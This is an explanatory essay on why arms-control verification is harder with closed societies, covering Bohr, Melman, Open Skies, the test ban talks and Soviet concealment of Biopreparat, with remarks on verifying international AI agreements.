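# Closed societies and asymmetric verification in cooperation with autocracies

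## What asymmetric verification means

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It is asymmetric when outsiders are more likely to discover a violation by one party than the same violation by another. The standard case is a treaty that sets the same limits for a democracy and an autocracy. To break the treaty in secret, the democratic government would have to hide the violation from reporters, courts, opposition parties and its own employees, who are free to resign, leave the country and talk. An autocratic government can censor newspapers, instruct judges and decide who may travel, so an engineer there who learns of a forbidden weapon has hardly anyone to tell and a lot to lose by telling them.

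A closed society is a state whose government controls the press, courts, travel and association, so that citizens can rarely expose what it hides. Some states are more closed than others, and a state can become more or less closed over time. Most of the writing on the subject uses the Soviet Union as its model, yet between 1986 and 1989 the Soviet Union opened parts of its nuclear weapons and missile defense programs to international scrutiny, which the physicist Frank von Hippel discussed at the Open World Conference (2025).

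The problem dates back to the first nuclear weapons, and artificial intelligence has revived it. In a joint AI project, several states would develop the most advanced AI together, pooling researchers, money and computing power. A member could use the shared knowledge in a secret rival effort, keep advancing while its partners followed the common rules, and end up as the only state with the capability the project was meant to share.

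### Where the evidence comes from

Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues point out in *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (1982) that a state gains from an arms control agreement only so far as the other parties comply. It therefore wants some assurance beyond their word, which it can seek in three ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to check others without their help. In on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility. In societal verification, citizens, journalists, scientists or employees expose violations. The lawyer Barry Portnoy complained in *Arms Control Procedure* (1971) that politicians and academics had come to discuss satellites and inspectors and almost completely ignored citizens.

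Closed borders interfere least with national technical means, such as satellites. A satellite passes over Siberia as easily as over Nevada, but in Siberia its operators get less help from local newspapers and trade directories in deciding where to point the camera.

Inspectors are more exposed to the host's control, because they need its consent to enter and depend on it for where they may go and whom they may meet. According to the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970, and Moscow usually rejected any inspection before general disarmament. In the test ban talks of the late 1950s and early 1960s, Washington came down from 20 inspections a year to seven, and Moscow would not go above three. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm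 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces this bargaining and takes the Soviet fear of espionage seriously. Access good enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses, which specialists call the transparency-security trade-off. Open states face this trade-off too. When a senator doubted that Americans would want communists running around their defense plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that Lockheed would not much like Soviet colonels in its secret workshops. But a closed state gives up more with each visit, because less about it is already public.

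Societal verification suffers most. Portnoy listed four things it requires: enough people willing to report, a safe channel, a fair chance that they will learn of a violation and recognize it, and an authority able to sort true reports from false ones. A police state can frighten people out of reporting and close the channel. It can also tell each worker only what the job requires, so a machinist could make parts for a banned missile without knowing it.

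That loss matters because citizens see what the other sources miss. Portnoy divided the life of a weapon into research, testing, production and deployment. Seismometers can detect nuclear tests and satellites can detect deployed missiles, but research and production happen indoors, and inspectors could never visit every building that might house them. Some of the people who work inside already know what goes on there. AI development also happens mostly indoors. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can use satellites and spies to learn roughly what another state invests in chips and electricity, but cannot reliably learn what it computes with them.

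### Early arguments for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the Anglo-American atomic bomb project. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that preventing "a competition prepared in secrecy" would require openness about industry and military preparations, which governments would hardly consider without a guarantee of common security in return. In a 1945 memorandum he wrote that every major technical enterprise, civilian or military, would have to be open to international control. By 1948 he was urging the American Secretary of State to offer full mutual openness without waiting for a treaty on atomic energy. He argued that a government that refused would in effect admit that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

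Bohr published these texts in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), which called for an "open world" with common knowledge of social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country. He politely acknowledged the asymmetry, conceding that removing barriers would demand greater changes from countries building "new social structures" in "temporary seclusion" than from countries used to international contact. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world to be not quite in character for the Soviet Union. Moscow would have had to give up far more than Washington for the same opening, which partly explains why the idea went nowhere. Bohr also left mostly unanswered how to tell a state that had really opened from one that had only announced it.

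Seymour Melman of Columbia University had a more practical scheme. His *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) reports on a study of whether inspectors could police a ban on making major weapons. Melman thought they could make cheating extremely difficult, though never impossible, and he acknowledged gaps. Governments can disguise budgets, builders can assemble missile guidance from ordinary electronic parts, and nobody had a good way to confirm a declared stock of existing weapons. These methods all involve looking for things, but secret production also takes a great many people. Melman estimated that building the 200 to 400 large missiles that could devastate a major country would take between 40,000 and 80,000 years of labor. Any one of those workers could expose the program by defecting.

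Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people work on a secret program and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. A large workforce can therefore make exposure likely even when each person is very unlikely to cause it. But if fear cuts each person's chance to one in a million, the chance of exposure drops to about 1 percent with the same workforce. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In Melman's own case of Weimar Germany, which rearmed in secret after the First World War, much of the population shared the government's purpose, and people who approve of a secret all tend to keep it.

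Melman called his remedy "inspection by the people". The treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect informants and if necessary help them move abroad. Reports would travel by ordinary post, and the inspectorate would regularly mail itself test letters to catch any government that tampered with them. Pollsters in six countries asked people whether they would report someone they knew to be secretly making forbidden weapons. In Japan 83 percent of respondents said yes, as did 80 percent in the United States, 73 percent in West Germany, 63 percent in both France and India, and 50 percent in Britain. Portnoy cautioned that the question referred to "someone" in the country, and that it is unclear how many people took this to include their own government.

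None of the six was a closed society. Melman had no comparable figures for the Soviet Union and doubted that such a poll would mean much there, since it assumes that people can dissent without fear of serious reprisal. Unless conditions there changed, he wrote, inspection in the Soviet sphere "would have to be based almost entirely upon monitoring by the inspectorate". But he hoped that the inspectors' presence, and their repeated requests for the public's help, might ease those conditions a little.

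Lewis Bohn arrived at a similar plan independently. The principle in RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) is to look for violations "in people, not in places". Bohn worried about plots too small for an ordinary citizen to stumble on. According to Crawford and colleagues' summary of his papers, he wanted each country to list perhaps a thousand people for closer questioning, with lie detectors if these proved reliable, and he suggested that inspectors stage dummy violations to see whether anybody reported them. For a nuclear test ban, he proposed regular questioning of about a hundred top officials and scientists, and asylum for scientists who came forward.

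Melman and Bohn were in effect trying to create by treaty what an open society already has. But every device they proposed needs the cooperation of the government whose violations it is meant to expose. Portnoy could not see how an inspectorate would deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave, against a hostile state. When a scientist put the plan to Nikita Khrushchev in September 1960, Khrushchev said he would sign such a proposal at any time, but his signature would not have made it safe for a Soviet engineer to post the letter. Portnoy also recorded the opposite view, that autocratic rule might produce more informants than the West would, and he thought that any visible effort to silence them would point to a violation.

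His own proposal, a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, includes this asymmetry by design. Assurance of Soviet compliance would come mainly from monitoring missile tests from outside the Soviet Union, and assurance of American compliance mainly from the openness of American society, as seen in congressional debates, budget requests, contracts and the press.

Andrei Sakharov helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident, and when he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 the authorities would not let him travel to Oslo (Sakharov Foundation, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*). In his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (1975), he called disarmament and international security "inconceivable without an open society", by which he meant freedom of information and conscience, the right to publish, and the right to travel and to choose one's country.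 This goes further than Melman, for whom a closed society takes away a useful supplement to inspection. Sakharov held that international inspection groups themselves presuppose greater social openness. He also said that some 300,000 Soviet Germans wanted to emigrate to West Germany under a quota of 5,000 a year, which meant a wait of sixty years. Such a quota would obstruct any scheme that offers informants a new life abroad.

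### Three claims that need separating

People who cite this history often conflate three claims: that closed states can hide more, that they cheat more, and that cooperating with them is therefore unwise. Each claim rests on different evidence, of different strength.

The best-supported claim is that closed states can hide more, though how much more is open to dispute. SIPRI contrasts an American "glut" of budget documents, congressional hearings, trade journals and leaks with almost nothing relevant in open Soviet sources, but argues that people exaggerate the resulting trouble. It cites Colby, who said that American intelligence had learned over thirty years to penetrate the secrecy around Soviet weapons and forces. His statement is good evidence about missiles and armies, which are large and sit outdoors, but much weaker evidence about laboratories. Portnoy argued that neither superpower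 could add enough missiles to tip the balance without thousands of its citizens knowing, but that a small secret group might evade a total ban by putting together three or four warheads.

SIPRI also points out that Washington needed more proof than Moscow. Washington had more difficulty gathering evidence, and it also had to persuade more people. A treaty needed two thirds of the Senate, and any doubter could take the case to the newspapers, whereas in Moscow only a handful of leaders had to be satisfied.

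Closed states have more opportunity to cheat, but they do not necessarily cheat more, because they also need a motive. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he also expects the consequences to outweigh his gains. A government that expects no punishment may therefore cheat openly. A 1968 study by R. D. Burns of treaties from 1919 to 1939, which Portnoy quotes, found that compliance depended on how an agreement came about, with states violating agreements that others had imposed on them and mostly keeping those they had negotiated. Weimar Germany, the best-known violator of an imposed treaty, was a parliamentary republic. A count of known violations cannot settle the question either. If closed states hide more of their violations, the count misses a larger share of theirs, and nobody knows how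 much larger.

The last claim, that cooperation is unwise, does not follow even if the other two are true. Whether cooperation is wise depends on what the agreement is worth and how much harm an undetected violation would do. Melman thought the gains from slowing the arms race were well worth some risk of successful evasion. Sakharov insisted on openness, but he also called broad cooperation between the blocs a vital necessity for peace and sketched a disarmament agreement of his own. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing germ weapons, on these grounds. It admitted that the ban was hard to verify in relatively closed societies, but thought the weapons were of doubtful use and unlikely to shift the military balance. The Soviet Union was by then building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons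 program behind a civilian front. The agency had allowed for such cheating, at least in principle, but its case depended on the cheating not mattering much.

It would be hard to say that of advanced AI. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as highly verifiable even today, because a shared institution can normally show its members what happens to the resources they contribute. But a secret program would use resources that a member never contributed. Finding it is more like checking computation in data centers across a whole country, which Harack and colleagues judge impossible to verify now but feasible after about five years of serious effort. People who work on a secret program could also report it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protections among four ways to check AI developers, along with audits, software records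 and mechanisms built into chips. These protections are most useful where employees can safely use them.

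## The Open Skies proposal of 1955 and why the Soviet Union rejected it

In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva for the first East-West summit in ten years. During talks on disarmament on 21 July, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments. Each could also photograph the other's territory from the air as much as it chose and take the pictures home to study. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, gave both countries the same rights, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

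The proposal did not limit any weapons. Eisenhower explained in his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) that nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or an accounting method that could establish what it actually spent on arms. He thought many past proposals promised more than inspectors could check. Preparations for a surprise attack looked easier to monitor, since bombers need airfields and armies need roads, and aerial cameras can photograph both. Arms cuts could follow once inspection had proved effective.

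American negotiators gave a United Nations disarmament subcommittee the details at the end of August, and the arms control researcher Jane Boulden summarizes them in *Open Skies* (1990). The blueprints would list the strength, command structure and location of all major units, including reserves and paramilitary forces, along with every military plant. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information simultaneously, so that neither could receive the other's and then delay handing over its own. Observers on the ground would spot-check the lists. Each country would fly its own aircraft with its own cameras, and a representative of the host country would be aboard every flight.

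### What Washington expected

The idea came from a panel of experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant to the president, had gathered at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. Max Millikan of MIT had heard people discuss mutual aerial inspection at an arms control meeting, and the panel liked it. According to Boulden, the panel believed that the United States led in most kinds of military power but might lose much of that lead within five years. It wanted a proposal to test Moscow. If the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection, a worthwhile treaty might be possible, and if it refused, Washington could begin a large spending program to stay ahead.

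John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was cool toward the plan at first, and on 12 July he told Rockefeller that he also had "grave question" about the president taking such advice from outside the State Department, as he noted in *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955). Eight days later he supported the plan. In a top secret message to Washington, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, he reported that the military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviets. The offer would also look spectacular and might spoil the propaganda value of the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb". It had to seem spontaneous, so nobody in Washington was to hint that it had been planned.

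Some officials in Washington expected the Soviets to refuse. Charles Taquey, who reviewed the panel's work for the government in June, objected in *Critique of the Quantico Papers* (1955) that it was beneath the president's dignity to make proposals "which we know the enemy will reject". He was objecting to the whole package, in which overflights were one item among many. The historian Marc Trachtenberg concludes in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that officials took a probable Soviet refusal for granted. He calls the plan admittedly one-sided and quotes Eisenhower as saying that the flights "would undoubtedly benefit us more than the Russians". In his view, the administration's arms control policy was largely a charade for world opinion.

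The record of a closed meeting a week after the summit makes it hard to fully accept that the offer was just propaganda. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan as if it were a propaganda stunt, and wanted to send Moscow a detailed note. Eisenhower was ready to accept some Soviet inspection proposals if that would help, and a task force was already drafting. People who see an offer as mere propaganda don't usually talk this way in private. Trachtenberg himself recommends a 1987 dissertation by Charles Appleby that takes the policy much more seriously than he does.

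The two readings can be reconciled. Soviet acceptance would have given Washington a great deal of intelligence, while rejection would have given it a propaganda victory and an argument for rearming. A government can sincerely make such an offer while expecting it to be rejected. But an offer that benefits the side making it either way proves little about that side's good faith, and the Soviet leaders could see this.

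### The Soviet objections

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired that afternoon's session. Eisenhower later remembered him saying that the proposal seemed to have real merit, but the American telegram from the session records him saying only that the leaders' frank statements would no doubt be important. The real answer came at the buffet from Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took notes, and in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) he called Khrushchev's reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said politely that the flights would merely let both intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, while armaments stayed as they were or even grew. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs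 of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

Bulganin's first public objections, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet on 4 August, were milder. He said aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so large that one could conceal anything in them. He also complained that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. The magazine of the US Air Force Association pointed out in *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) that these objections conflicted, since there is no reason to want more photographs if they are useless.

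Bulganin made a better case in his letter to Eisenhower of 19 September. As Boulden quotes it, he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but thought that all states should submit it to an international control body. He also found it "impossible not to see" that the American plan omitted forces and installations outside the two countries. The United States had bombers at bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union had no similar bases near the United States, so a plan limited to the two homelands would have left a large part of the American threat unphotographed. The American Intelligence Advisory Committee (1955) had privately noted the same gap in August, writing that inspection might have to go beyond the continental limits of the two countries, and American negotiators soon broadened the offer to include overseas bases. Moscow also wanted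 the public to hear its side, and on 25 September Scînteia Tineretului (1955), the newspaper of Romania's communist youth union, printed the text of the letter on its front page.

Eisenhower, who had just had a heart attack, could send only a short reply. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), he wrote that he was encouraged that Bulganin was giving the idea such full consideration. By then, American agencies had begun to learn how much work Soviet acceptance would require. A task force report that the Intelligence Advisory Committee approved in late September opened with a warning of "a series of expanding problems" in designing the inspection system.

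Soviet diplomats objected most strongly, then and later, that Open Skies offered control without disarmament. They had some grounds for suspicion. In 1952 the Western powers proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. According to the magazine, Washington believed at the time that the communists would never agree, but in May 1955 they did. Washington, which would have had to thin out its overseas bases, then suspended its earlier positions and would discuss little except aerial inspection. Britain and France were unhappy with this, and the French delegate Jules Moch eventually said in public that cameras would miss properly camouflaged rocket launchers.

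In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, offered to consider aerial photography favorably, but only in the final stage of an agreement to cut arms and ban atomic weapons. Neither superpower thought such a ban was enforceable, so this was close to a refusal. The UN General Assembly backed Open Skies in December by 56 votes to 7, in a resolution that also asked for whatever disarmament was feasible. Khrushchev attacked the plan in a speech two weeks later. The following spring Washington suggested a trial in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the subcommittee, dismissed that too. By the summer he was referring to "those notorious photo-reconnaissance flights".

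### Equal access and unequal loss

The strongest Soviet argument against the proposal was that the flights would reveal much more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats never quite made this argument, since they could hardly do so without admitting how closed and how weak their country was, but Americans did. The magazine estimated that anyone could hire a private plane and photograph 99 percent of American territory without much risk, and assumed that Soviet agents had done so long ago. With what Americans also published about their own forces, the Soviet Union already had most of the information the flights would have provided. American knowledge of the Soviet interior was patchy, because reconnaissance planes could not get far past the border and the camera balloons that Washington disguised as weather research drifted with the wind.

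Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and the Soviet Union each have 100 important military sites. The Soviet Union already knows where 90 of the American sites are, while the United States knows where 30 of the Soviet sites are. If Open Skies revealed every site, the Soviet Union would learn of 10 new ones and the United States would learn of 70. Both countries would have the same rights under the proposal, but the Soviet Union would give up seven times as many secret locations.

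Washington might also have used the pictures to plan a nuclear first strike. Trachtenberg argues that Eisenhower's defense policy assumed that in a war the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, and effectively enough to prevent large-scale Soviet retaliation. To do that, it needed to know where the Soviet bombers were. Soviet flights over America would not have given Moscow much protection. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said privately that he could mount a surprise attack on Russia no matter how much overflight there was. Soviet delegates complained that the flights would serve to identify targets, and on this evidence they were right to worry.

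Secrecy also hid the Soviet Union's relative military weakness. American analysts in the mid-1950s were predicting a fleet of several hundred heavy Soviet bombers that the Soviet Union never built. Overestimating Soviet strength gave the United States a reason to be careful, and accurate photographs would have removed it. Khrushchev made a similar argument in his memoirs, writing that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak and that this might have encouraged an attack. The magazine suggested that the Soviet Union also wanted to keep its labor camps from being photographed.

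None of these motives requires that Moscow was planning to cheat. There was nothing yet to cheat on.

### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman turned this problem into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Weapons are expensive, and two rivals who both arm often end up poorer, with about the same relative strength as before. Both would do better to agree on fewer weapons, so Coe and Vaynman ask why such agreements have historically been rare.

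They argue that each rival could gain by signing and then arming in secret, so neither will sign without monitoring good enough to catch a cheat in time. But monitoring reveals more than compliance. An inspector who counts bombers also learns where they are parked, how well they are defended and how many of them work. The inspector's government can use that knowledge in a war, or to drive a harder bargain by threatening one, and it cannot credibly promise not to. If monitoring reveals too much, the inspected state is safer without the agreement.

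An agreement is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating (*a*) is no greater than the most access that the inspected state can safely grant (*b*). When *a* is greater, the rivals keep arming even if both would honor a treaty. Being a closed society tends to raise *a*, because rivals need more formal access to make up for the missing reporters and defectors, and to lower *b*, because each visit harms the inspected state more.

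A government's refusal to admit inspectors therefore does not prove that it is cheating. Sometimes it does have something illegal to hide, but a government that is keeping every promise may also refuse because it is weak or fears the inspectors' employers. Coe and Vaynman apply this argument to the superpowers in the Cold War, the great powers between the world wars, and Iraq's resistance to inspectors after 1991.

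Open Skies only partly fits the theory. Khrushchev complained about intelligence gathering, as the theory predicts the weaker and more secretive side would. The Soviet counterproposal also fits, since a state that has to accept some observation can be expected to prefer the kind that reveals least. Moscow wanted ground posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where observers would see an army gathering but learn little about the rest of the country. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he had offered to accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets would accept his, and that Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out".

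Open Skies does not fully fit Coe and Vaynman's bargain, in which a state accepts exposure in return for fewer weapons, because it offered exposure without the arms reductions. Its benefit was reassurance about surprise attack, which LeMay thought it could not provide. Moscow might therefore have refused even if the photographs had revealed very little. It may also have been haggling. According to the magazine, the Soviets saw how badly Washington wanted the flights and demanded the troop ceiling in return. Most of these accounts are American guesses about Soviet motives, and we cannot tell from them how much each motive mattered.

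### Pictures without permission

The United States was already developing a way to photograph Soviet territory without Soviet consent. In late 1954 Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters. It first flew in early August 1955, about two weeks after his Geneva speech, and began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar tracked the flights, and Moscow protested quietly because a public protest would have revealed that it could not shoot the plane down. It first shot one down on 1 May 1960. That August the United States recovered the first film capsule from a Corona satellite, and the film in that one capsule covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

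Satellites raised the legal question of overflight again, and the Soviet Union inadvertently helped to settle it when Sputnik, launched in October 1957, passed over the United States without permission. A draft letter from Eisenhower to Bulganin the next month, preserved in CIA files, recalled the Geneva offer and said that Washington did not intend to protest peaceful Soviet overflights, even if the satellites observed American military activity. The United States was giving away very little, for the same reason as in 1955.

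The photographs showed that the Soviet bomber fleet was small, as Khrushchev had feared they would. By September 1961 American analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than Khrushchev's boasts had led people to expect. The following month a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. Some historians count this exposure among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. But the attack he feared never came, and the U-2 pictures had helped Eisenhower resist demands for a larger buildup. The Soviet leaders turned out to be too pessimistic about how Washington would use what it learned, although nobody in Moscow could have known this in 1955.

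### From three inspections to a treaty

The test ban talks show the trade-off more clearly than Open Skies does, because they involved an actual limit to verify. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. The talks stalled in early 1963, with Moscow offering three inspections a year and Washington asking for seven.

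The small gap of four inspections a year was probably not the real obstacle to a treaty. President Kennedy needed a figure he could defend in the Senate. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as likely spies and believed he had already made a large political concession by agreeing to admit any. The two governments resolved the dispute by narrowing the treaty. In August 1963 they and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory without inspectors. The treaty still allowed underground testing, which both superpowers continued for decades.

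The first limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, worked similarly. Each side relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. By then satellites were already photographing Soviet missile silos, so refusing to sign would have protected very few secrets about them. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, technology had already forced the exposure on Moscow, and the treaty added little to it.

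President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989. The treaty that members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed in Helsinki in March 1992 was far more cautious than Eisenhower's offer. It set a quota of flights for each member and limited camera resolution so that an analyst could recognize a tank but not study it closely. Host officials flew along, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. The flights were valuable to countries without spy satellites, but for the two that had them they were more a gesture of good faith, and those two could easily be led to doubt that the treaty was worthwhile.

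The Treaty on Open Skies entered into force in 2002, and its members flew more than 1,500 missions under it. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to target critical infrastructure in America and Europe. Soviet officials had made almost the same objection to the American plan in 1955. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get guarantees that the remaining members would not pass their pictures of Russia to Washington. It had also wanted to keep its right to photograph American forces in Europe, much as Bulganin had wanted the 1955 plan to include bases in third countries. The treaty remains in force among the other members, mostly European states and Canada, but it no longer covers the United States or Russia,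 the two countries for which Eisenhower first proposed the idea.

Mark Daley argued in August 2026 that the same difficulty applies to AI, where better monitoring can also mean better spying. A system able to confirm that a data center is not training a forbidden model may have to look closely at the center's other work, and could pick up a rival's methods or a military customer's business. A government would be revealing how far behind it is or, if it is ahead, giving away its lead. The 1992 treaty dealt with this by limiting what the cameras could record. The equivalent for AI would be an instrument that reveals only whether someone has broken a rule, and the state that hosts it would need good reason to believe that it reveals nothing else.

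## How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms treaties about a month apart. Each could use satellites to check the other's compliance with the missile treaty, but not with the Biological Weapons Convention, because factories grow microbes in indoor tanks that look much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons program only months before signing the convention.

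### A ban without inspectors

The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. In Article I, as the UN disarmament office UNODA summarizes it, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. In Article II, they promise that within nine months they will destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful use.

Whether a stock of germs is legal depends on its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep dangerous microbes, but not in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory can legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so finding anthrax there does not prove a violation. The American Defense Intelligence Agency complained in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) that peaceful and military disease research are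 "virtually indistinguishable", which made cheating extremely difficult to identify.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors for the Soviet Union to deceive. Britain, which had given up its own germ weapons in the 1950s, proposed the treaty in 1969. Its original plan would have required countries to declare any facilities that could be useful for such weapons and open them to an international agency. Moscow opposed the treaty until 1971, then accepted it without the inspections. American and Soviet negotiators settled the final wording, and the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that they also dropped Britain's proposed ban on research.

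Washington had less reason to insist on inspections than it had in the test ban talks. President Nixon had renounced germ weapons in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and American officials doubted the weapons were of much use. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult it, or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Convention still has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. John Bolton, who led the American delegation, called it "dead", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*.

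Leitenberg dates the Soviet expansion to the very end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee approved it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), Raymond Zilinskas, Leitenberg's co-author on a history of the program, places the decision somewhere between 1969 and 1971 and mentions a top secret edict of 1971. Other accounts put the main decree in 1973. The documents are still secret, so nobody can establish the sequence, but whichever date is right, Moscow was building up its program while it was joining the treaty.

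The Soviet Union then also lied about the history of its offensive program, which dated from 1928. On 24 June 1975, its representative told the UN disarmament conference in Geneva that the country had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, had never had an offensive program, and so had nothing to destroy.

### A civilian agency with a military customer

The older part of the program belonged to the Ministry of Defense. It had a test site on an island in the Aral Sea and institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a military plant in 1979. The ministries of agriculture and health ran facilities too. The new part was Biopreparat, which the government set up in April 1974 as a civilian agency. It took its orders from the Defense Ministry's Fifteenth Directorate, a small group of officers who managed the whole weapons program. Biopreparat staff called the ministry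 "the Customer". The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and animal feed, and Biopreparat looked like one more branch of it.

Biopreparat did most of its weapons work at five sites. Obolensk, south of Moscow, specialized in bacteria, and Vector, near Novosibirsk in Siberia, in viruses. An institute in Leningrad worked on ways to process the microbes, one at Lyubuchany studied the immune system, and Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was a development and production plant. Biopreparat also had about forty smaller units, including reserve factories that made ordinary products in peacetime and could switch to weapons if war seemed near. A state with enough of these factories can keep a smaller stockpile, which leaves less for spies to find.

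The best-known staff figures come from Kanatjan Alibekov, a military doctor who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek after moving to the United States. The memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) puts the whole program at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, including about 30,000 at Biopreparat. Other estimates for Biopreparat run up to 40,000. These totals include people who built equipment or did civilian work, so they do not measure how many people were making weapons.

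Alibek was well placed to know how many people worked for him, but researchers do not accept everything in his memoir. It describes a 1988 meeting to plan germ warheads for the SS-18, a long-range missile. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody completed or tested such a warhead, and Leitenberg notes that the story does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings by American officials.

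### Two cover stories

Each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories, which the Soviets called "legends". Leitenberg describes them in lecture slides published by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. The "open legend", meant for neighbors and other outsiders, was that the institute did civilian work. About 15 percent of the work really was civilian, so there was usually something harmless to point to.

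Omutninsk, a complex in the forests of western Russia where Alibek trained in 1975, officially made pesticides. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there. The guards at the gate wore no uniforms, and children played in part of the grounds. Recruits practiced with harmless microbes on the pesticide production line. The regular workers did not know what the training was for, so they took the recruits for spoiled graduates and had them scrub floors. Alibek thought an outsider could have mistaken the complex for one of the dozens of factory towns in remote parts of the country.

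The pesticide story did not explain why an institute needed an electric fence. People who noticed the security, or who worked behind it, were told the "closed legend", in which the institute was developing defenses against enemy germ weapons. The Convention allows such work, and any government might want to keep it secret. The story was more believable because the Soviet Union did have a defensive program, code-named Problem 5. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, describes how Health Ministry institutes tested antibiotics and vaccines for it, mostly without knowing that an offensive program, code-named Ferment, existed. When a regional official asked what the local Biopreparat institute was doing, staff said that the work was defensive and therefore secret. Anyone who saw through the pesticide story was likely to believe this one, because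 it seemed to be the secret that the first story was hiding.

In 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began sending the United Nations annual declarations about their defensive research. The Soviet declaration that year named several institutes that really did belong to Problem 5, the Soviet defensive program, but Moscow falsely maintained that it had no offensive program.

Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had one.

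That is less than 1 percent, and keeping the share so small greatly reduces the chance that an employee will expose the program. Suppose again, using the invented figure from the earlier example of a secret workforce, that each person who knows the truth has an independent one in 10,000 chance of exposing it. If all 4,200 employees at Vector knew, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4,200, or about 34 percent. If only 30 knew, the chance is 0.3 percent.

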